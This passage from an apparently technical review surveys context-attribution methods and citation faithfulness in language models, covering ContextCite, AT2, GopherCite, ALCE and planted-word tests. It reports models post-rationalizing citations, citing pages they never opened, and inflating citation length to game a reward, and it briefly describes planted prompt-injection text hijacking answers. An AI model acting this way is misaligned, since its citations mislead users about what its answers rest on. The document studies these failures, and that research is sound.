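One can also search directly for a set of sentences that is enough for the answer. Finding the smallest such set is intractable in general, but Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, found small ones by backward selection. (This is the SIS method that Bassan and colleagues compared with their own network.)

1. Start with the full context and choose a threshold for the probability of the answer, such as 0.8.
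2. Try removing each remaining sentence, and drop the one whose removal does the least harm. Repeat until nothing is left.
3. Starting from an empty context, put the sentences back in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. These sentences form a sufficient set.
4. Remove this set from the full context and search the rest for another one. Stop when the rest is no longer enough for the answer.

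Step 2 continues until the context is empty because the probability can fall below the threshold and then recover after further removals. Stopping early could therefore miss a smaller set.

The method handles both cases from the table correctly. If either sentence about Ulm is enough, it returns two sets with one sentence each. For the question about the director, it returns one set containing both sentences. If the model can answer without any context, the method returns nothing, which is reasonable when the answer comes from parametric knowledge.

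Its drawback is that it needs many model runs. With 100 sentences, finding the first set takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs, although the model can do the runs within each round in parallel.

| Method | Runs for 100 sentences | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Negative joint effect | Positive joint effect |
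| Backward selection | 5,050 for the first set | Two sets of one | One set of two |

One compromise is to apply backward selection only to the five sentences that ContextCite scores highest, which adds 15 runs. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems (2026)* describes a related approach for messages that influence a group of language models. This approach narrows the messages down to a small core, tests every subset of the core (only 32 subsets for five messages), and labels the core messages as redundant or jointly necessary.

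Researchers also use backward selection on the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens? (2026)* notes that remeasuring importance after every deletion captures interactions that leave-one-out misses. The result may not be the smallest possible set. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces (2026)* states that the search guarantees only that no single remaining step can be removed.

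### Reading attention instead of removing text

A model's attention weights are already available after it answers, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Averages over all attention heads are unreliable, as ContextCite's tests showed, but some heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads a football report and is asked about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. When the model answered, one head attended to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while others attended to unrelated words.

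Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a sentence s is

Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the sentence while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is the learned weight of that head. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as linear fits that used many removals for each answer. It also worked well on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

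In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to System One models, which are fast classifiers that are built from language models and choose from fixed options without writing text. They trained a formula to predict leave-one-out scores from attention. The formula adds 2 to 7% to the time for a decision, while ContextCite with 128 removals takes 68 to 88 times as long.

On 3,279 questions from seven datasets, Jevidence agreed with human-marked evidence more closely than leave-one-out did, although it had learned only from leave-one-out scores. The two methods were about equal where removing one sentence could change the decision. Jevidence did better on repeated facts and on questions that the model could answer without the context. A model can attend to both copies of a repeated fact even when removing one has no effect.

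However, Jevidence also found the right evidence when the model's decision was wrong. In another test, the model had to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct. Replacing the correct proposal with a wrong one, or with the letter x, hardly affected how well Jevidence found the marked evidence, but leave-one-out sometimes did over 60% worse. Cheng and colleagues present Jevidence's stability as robustness, which fits their stated aim of finding text relevant to the question. But it raises doubt about faithfulness, because evidence that stays the same whatever the model decides can't explain the decision. The model may have read the right passage and misused it, but these experiments don't show whether it did.

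### How accurate the scores are now

Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on newer models. Besides ContextCite and AttriBoT, they tested TracLLM, which searches long contexts by removing parts of them, and TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states. The table gives the average top-1 drop and the rank correlation on HotpotQA. The drops are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, drop | Llama 3 8B, correlation | Qwen3 8B, drop | Qwen3 8B, correlation | Qwen3 32B, drop | Qwen3 32B, correlation |
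|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 0.87 | 45.2 | 0.87 | 26.5 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3 | 0.76 | 92.2 | 0.85 | 27.0 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 22.3 | 0.71 | 88.7 | 0.81 | 25.8 | 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.11 |

ContextCite is the best at predicting the effect of random removals, which is what it is fitted to do. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out removes each sentence in turn and finds the one whose removal causes the largest drop. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so its low figure on Llama 3 8B suggests that its shortcuts often missed that sentence, or that the researchers ran it differently.

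Trinh and colleagues also trained the models on some of the documents and then scored the context again. Scores generally fell with three of the four methods. They consider this a fault because the passages still support the answers. But a method that measures the effect of removing a passage should give it a lower score if the model no longer needs it.

The more serious problem is that the scores don't show where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removal effects could distinguish claims drawn from the context from those drawn from memory. On their measure, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. ContextCite scored 0.51 on one of them, no better than chance. As with comprehensiveness, removing a passage has little effect whenever the model has another copy of the fact or remembers it. This also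 matters for systems that train models to cite by rewarding them for citing text whose removal changes the answer.

ContextCite can also miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier part of the answer. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. ContextCite may find no source for his age, because it keeps the earlier sentence in place and the age follows from it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs (2025)* presents a method that traces influence through such intermediate text, which matters more when a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers.

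### When the evidence doesn't support the answer

None of these methods checks whether the selected text supports the answer. For example, backward selection could return only the sentence about Bong Joon-ho's birth. A model may guess the right year from that sentence without information about who directed *Parasite*.

The mismatch is useful when the answer is wrong. If a model wrongly answers "Berlin" because it misread the sentence about Einstein's move there, removing that sentence should make "Berlin" much less likely. The sentence will get a high score, so an editor can find the source of the error.

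Sometimes the text that influences an answer isn't about the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained planted text, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a protester against the Vietnam War who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the researchers removed the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real reason for the refusal, in a sentence that a search for text supporting a refusal would have missed.

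## Quotations and citations written by the model

Context attribution takes extra computation or access to a model's internal state, so most people who use chatbots never see its results. They see quotations and citations that the model writes itself. Because the model produces these token by token like the rest of the answer, they take little extra computation, but they also aren't guaranteed to identify the text the model relied on.

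### Verbatim quotes

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. The system searches Google for the question and gives the model long extracts from the results. The model then writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the system allows only tokens that continue an exact passage of the document, so the model can't invent or alter a quote. In an example about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the answer is "A Great Dane dog" and the quoted sentence includes "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

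GopherCite writes the answer before the quotation:

p(answer, quote | C, Q) = p(answer | C, Q) × p(quote | C, Q, answer)

The model therefore picks a quotation for an answer it has already given, whereas attribute-first systems choose the text before they write. This order makes post-rationalization possible, though the quotation can still be faithful because the model read the documents before it answered.

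Paid raters checked whether each GopherCite answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Both held for 80% of 115 factual questions and for 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Answers and evidence chosen by people reached 83.5% on the factual questions. GopherCite wrote 64 answers to each factual question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best one. Without this selection step, only 50.4% of the answers passed. When the system could decline the roughly 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for those that called for an explanation.

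The preference model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so it could not penalise a quotation that was misleading out of context. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite sometimes selected misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources. They also write that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence faithfully describes why the model made the claim.

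### Citation recall and precision

Because human raters are expensive, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic scores. In its benchmark, ALCE, a model answers from retrieved 100-word passages and cites its sources by number after each statement. A separate language model judges whether a text implies a statement.

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if the passages it cites, joined together, imply it. Otherwise it is 0.
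- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if the statement has a recall of 1 and the cited passage is not irrelevant. A passage is irrelevant if it doesn't imply the statement alone and the other cited passages still imply it without its help.

Suppose a model writes that the director of *Parasite* was born in 1969 and cites passage 1 on who directed the film, passage 2 on Bong Joon-ho's birth and passage 3 on an award. Together, the passages imply the statement, so recall is 1. Passages 1 and 2 are both needed, but passage 3 is irrelevant, so precision averaged over the three citations is 2/3.

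On ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision when given five passages. On ELI5, which collects questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. The scores can detect a crude form of post-rationalization. When ChatGPT answered without any documents and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3%, compared with 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

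Citations added after an answer is written can score about as well as the answering model's own. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations from answers by Llama-3.1-70B and had a much smaller model write new ones. The new citations had an F1 (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision) of 59.8, and Llama's own had 59.7. With answers from another large model, Mixtral-8x22B, the new citations had 61.0 and the originals 62.3. The small model didn't write the answers and had no information about what the large models had relied on, so the scores can't measure reliance.

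### Quotations inside the answer

When a citation gives only a passage number, the reader still has to find the relevant words. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) therefore had models write a document number and an exact quotation after every claim. Their framework, FullCite, has three methods for this. The first uses only instructions. The second restricts which tokens the model can write during the quotation, as GopherCite does. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces each slightly inaccurate quotation with the closest passage in the document the model named.

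The table shows F1 scores for finding the right document and the right passage. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in the first three rows. For the last row, Gemma-3-12B wrote the answers, and a search tool then looked for matching sentences.

| Method | ASQA, document | ASQA, passage | BioASQ, document | BioASQ, passage | ExpertQA, document | ExpertQA, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
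| Restricted tokens | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Corrected quotations | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
| Answer, then search | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

Models find the right document much more often than the right passage. On ASQA and ExpertQA, the search tool beat all three versions of FullCite, although it only starts once the answer is complete and so can't record what the model used. (ASQA is also an easy test here, with 1.6 documents per question on average.)

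On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of the citations went to the first two documents. If all five were equally useful and their order made no difference, this share would be 40%. Yeginbergen and colleagues also report what they call claim-citation faithfulness, but like the scores in ALCE, it measures whether the quotation supports the claim. They assess this by comparing the meanings of the claim and the quotation and by asking GPT-5.4 and human judges.

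### A definition of faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, the first version of the paper that introduced the term post-rationalization, call a citation of document a for statement s faithful if three conditions hold:

1. Document a is among the documents in the model's context.
2. Document a supports s.
3. Document a had a causal effect on s.

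Anyone can check the first condition, and the scores above test the second. Wallat and colleagues derive two potentially testable consequences from the third. One is that if the relevant information in a changes, the model should write something else or get the statement from another source, such as its memory. This is hard to test from outside, because a switch to memory leaves the statement unchanged. The other, on which they based their experiment, is that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

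### Planting words in other documents

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, and each had five retrieved passages. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites documents for short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers append one of these phrases to a document that the model had not cited for it.
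3. The model answers again with the altered documents.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the phrase.

Adding two words to an unrelated document does not make it a source for a claim, so Wallat and colleagues took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization. When they planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These figures cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

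From this, the paper concludes that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. That figure is the rate at which the model cited altered documents under one condition, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The paper acknowledges that testing a single model is limited evidence.

### The missing control

Mehedi Khan and Md. Shariful Islam Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, and added a control. They also ran the model on the same documents without the planted words and subtracted the results:

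effect of planting = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | words not planted)

The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 for one sentence and passage 3 for another, and the researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3. If they count any citation of passage 3 in the new answer, they will include the original citation. Counted this way, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cited the altered passage in 79 to 90% of cases. It cited the same passages in 100% of cases without any planted words, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited. The raw rate therefore reflects only how the researchers picked the passages.

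When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, planting had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the selected phrase, so their 55% may not have this fault, but they ran no control to rule it out.

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and without random sampling the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. For random passages, the models cited the unaltered passage in 17 of 7,625 control cases.

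Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and planted them in another document. In one example, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. After the researchers add the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger is still in the context.

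They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often, in percent, each model cited a relevant passage that it had not cited before the planting.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
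| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training on correct answers did not make the agents resist planted words. This is unsurprising, because an agent got its full reward whichever passage it cited. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, which is half the base rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a fall from 14% to 10%. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search for themselves, and they may cite differently when they search.

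The rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, not just those where the planted words came up again. But the words came up in 60 to 74% of answers even without planting, so counting only those cases could raise a rate of 14% to about 23% at most. The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document to its original citation. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original source to cite the altered one. The models and planted phrases also differed, and the two studies don't show how much each factor contributed.

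### Whether following planted words proves the original citation unfaithful

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge in their limitations that their results have another possible explanation, which is that a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This explanation is more convincing for a planted phrase that states a complete fact than for "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't say what he plays. They did not check by hand how often each explanation applies.

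Even when the new citation is clearly bad, the original one may have been faithful. A model could take its answer from the article about Ledger both times, then choose a passage to cite by matching words, which leads it to that article the first time and to the cartoon the second. The test then shows that the model chooses citations unreliably, but the original citation still identifies the text the answer came from.

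The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that post-rationalized every answer, but always cited the document that best supported it, would ignore the planted words and get a perfect score. The rate of following planted words is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. It is still worth measuring, because people shouldn't trust a citation that can be changed by planting four irrelevant words.

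According to *How Do LLMs Cite?*, faithfulness can't be observed from a model's input and output alone. The researchers therefore changed parts of the model's internal state to find the components that influence citing. By manipulating these components, they could make the model add citations it had left out. This helps control citations, but it does not show that the model used the cited source.

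### Stated evidence and measured influence

Researchers can also compare the sources a model cites with those whose removal affects its answer. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniTrace* for models that accept text, images, audio and video. Their method adds up the attention in the last third of a model's layers to find the most important passages, images or seconds of a recording. To check a selection, they replace it with silence, black frames or blank tokens, then compare the probability of the original answer with its probability when the same number of random units are hidden.

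When asked to cite its evidence after each sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave a valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, but in only 38% about audio and 31% about video. In audio answers that did cite something, hiding the units that OmniTrace selected lowered the probability 3.1 times as much as hiding the cited units. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no difference for video. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also made the answers worse, with accuracy on video questions falling from 72.3% to 55.3%.

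For documents, the comparison is less unfavorable at the level of single sentences, which are what citations are meant to support. Hiding the cited passages lowered the log-probability of the sentence by 0.349 per token more than hiding random ones, almost as much as hiding OmniTrace's selection did (0.376). The effect was also more specific to the cited sentence. Hiding the cited passages lowered its log-probability by 0.317 more than that of the other sentences in the answer, compared with 0.245 for OmniTrace. The results also varied between models. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited documents and video seconds mattered more than the ones OmniTrace selected, while the cited audio mattered less. A model's citations can evidently be quite informative for documents and close to useless for audio.

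In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) report a gap between cited and influential documents, but on much weaker evidence. Their system answered 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, and 53.53% of its answers were correct. Its citations had an average F1 of 71.55% when compared with the titles of the documents that people had marked. They measured influence for only one question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the two right documents out of ten. They removed each document in turn and labelled one cited document as used, the other as weak, and seven uncited documents as influential.

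These labels are weak evidence of which documents the answer depended on. The system couldn't read the model's probabilities, so the influence score measures how many words and citations change when the model answers again without a document. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so about half of the documents or more always qualify. The scores can't exceed 1 and averaged 0.97, so even the supposedly weak document must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document apparently made the model rewrite nearly everything, which shows that the wording was unstable, not that the answer depended on seven uncited documents.

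### Citing pages that the model never opened

When a model searches the web, a log of its actions can show that it did not read a cited page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. In 53.6% of its searches, GPT-5.6 Luna answered from the short previews in the search results without opening a page. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal and cited the company's website, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

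Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations identical search results. When the models opened no page, their answers were outdated in 6.4% of cases and their citations were "unfaithful" in 6.4%. When they opened a page and cited it, the rates were 1.3% and 2.3%. An "unfaithful" citation is one where the cited page contradicts the answer, so it fails the test of support. Citations that agree with an answer the model gave from memory are not counted as unfaithful.

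Models may open fewer pages for particular kinds of questions, so these differences don't prove that reading helps. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page itself, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page in its context, it accepted none. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its context. In a related test of Qwen3-8B, again with the page in context, the page influenced the model's internal state without determining its answer. The current club ranked above the old one in some middle-to-late layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last layers.

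### Rewarding citations for their effect

If training on correct answers doesn't improve citations, one can reward the citations themselves, usually for supporting the claims they are attached to. In *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, a language model gives each claim 1 point if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The model being trained can earn this reward by post-rationalizing, that is, by citing text that supports a claim but that it didn't use to make the claim.

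Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation for its measured effect instead. If the model cites the sentences E for a statement r, the reward is

log p(r | E, Q) − log p(r | C∖E, Q)

where the earlier parts of the answer stay in place throughout. This is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on a logarithmic scale, and the probability with the full context cancels out. The reward is high if the cited sentences alone keep the statement likely and removing them makes it unlikely.

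The invented probabilities from the section on ablation show when this works. When the model doesn't know the answer, the right evidence has a reward of ln(0.85/0.30) = 1.04, and an irrelevant sentence has a reward of about ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.89, assuming that removing it changes nothing. When the model knows the answer, the rewards are ln(0.85/0.88) = −0.03 and ln(0.84/0.90) = −0.07. The right evidence still has the higher reward, but the gap shrinks from 3.93 to 0.03, so small random effects could easily reverse the order. The reward therefore barely separates the right evidence from irrelevant sentences for facts that the model remembers, which is where post-rationalization is most likely.

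Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In one, the model writes ten possible citations for each statement, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In the other, they trained the model on 2,000 questions to prefer these citations to its original ones. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could already cite sentences. The table shows the model's citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of five datasets with long contexts.

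| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training | 77.9 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

ContextCite, which builds its citations from 256 random removals per statement, reached 68.9 with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Chuang and colleagues also trained that model to cite without human-made examples, starting from ContextCite's output. The trained model reached 71.5, but its score for correct answers fell from 71.7 to 64.7.

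This F1 is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support the statement. The gains show that rewarding influence improves support, which makes sense because a passage that a model relies on usually supports what it writes. They don't directly measure how much more faithful the citations became.

The model can also often raise its reward just by citing more text, because a longer citation gives more support for the statement when kept and makes the statement less likely when removed. In one version of the training, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the original citations when these were shorter than the preferred ones, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad. With this change, F1 rose to 71.5 and citations averaged 105.7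 tokens.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test in training, penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute and require no second model as a judge. However, they always plant the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore the last few words. It could also avoid the penalty by post-rationalizing more carefully.

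SelfCite's reward changes which sentences the model cites but doesn't make the answer depend on them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for correct answers often write reasoning before the answer that has no effect on it, and that adding a reward for causal importance increases the effect. *CRoS* (2026) describes a similar reward, which the model receives only if its answer is correct. Rewards of this kind could also make a model depend more on the documents it cites. But a model that depends on its documents will also repeat their mistakes, including some it could have corrected from memory.
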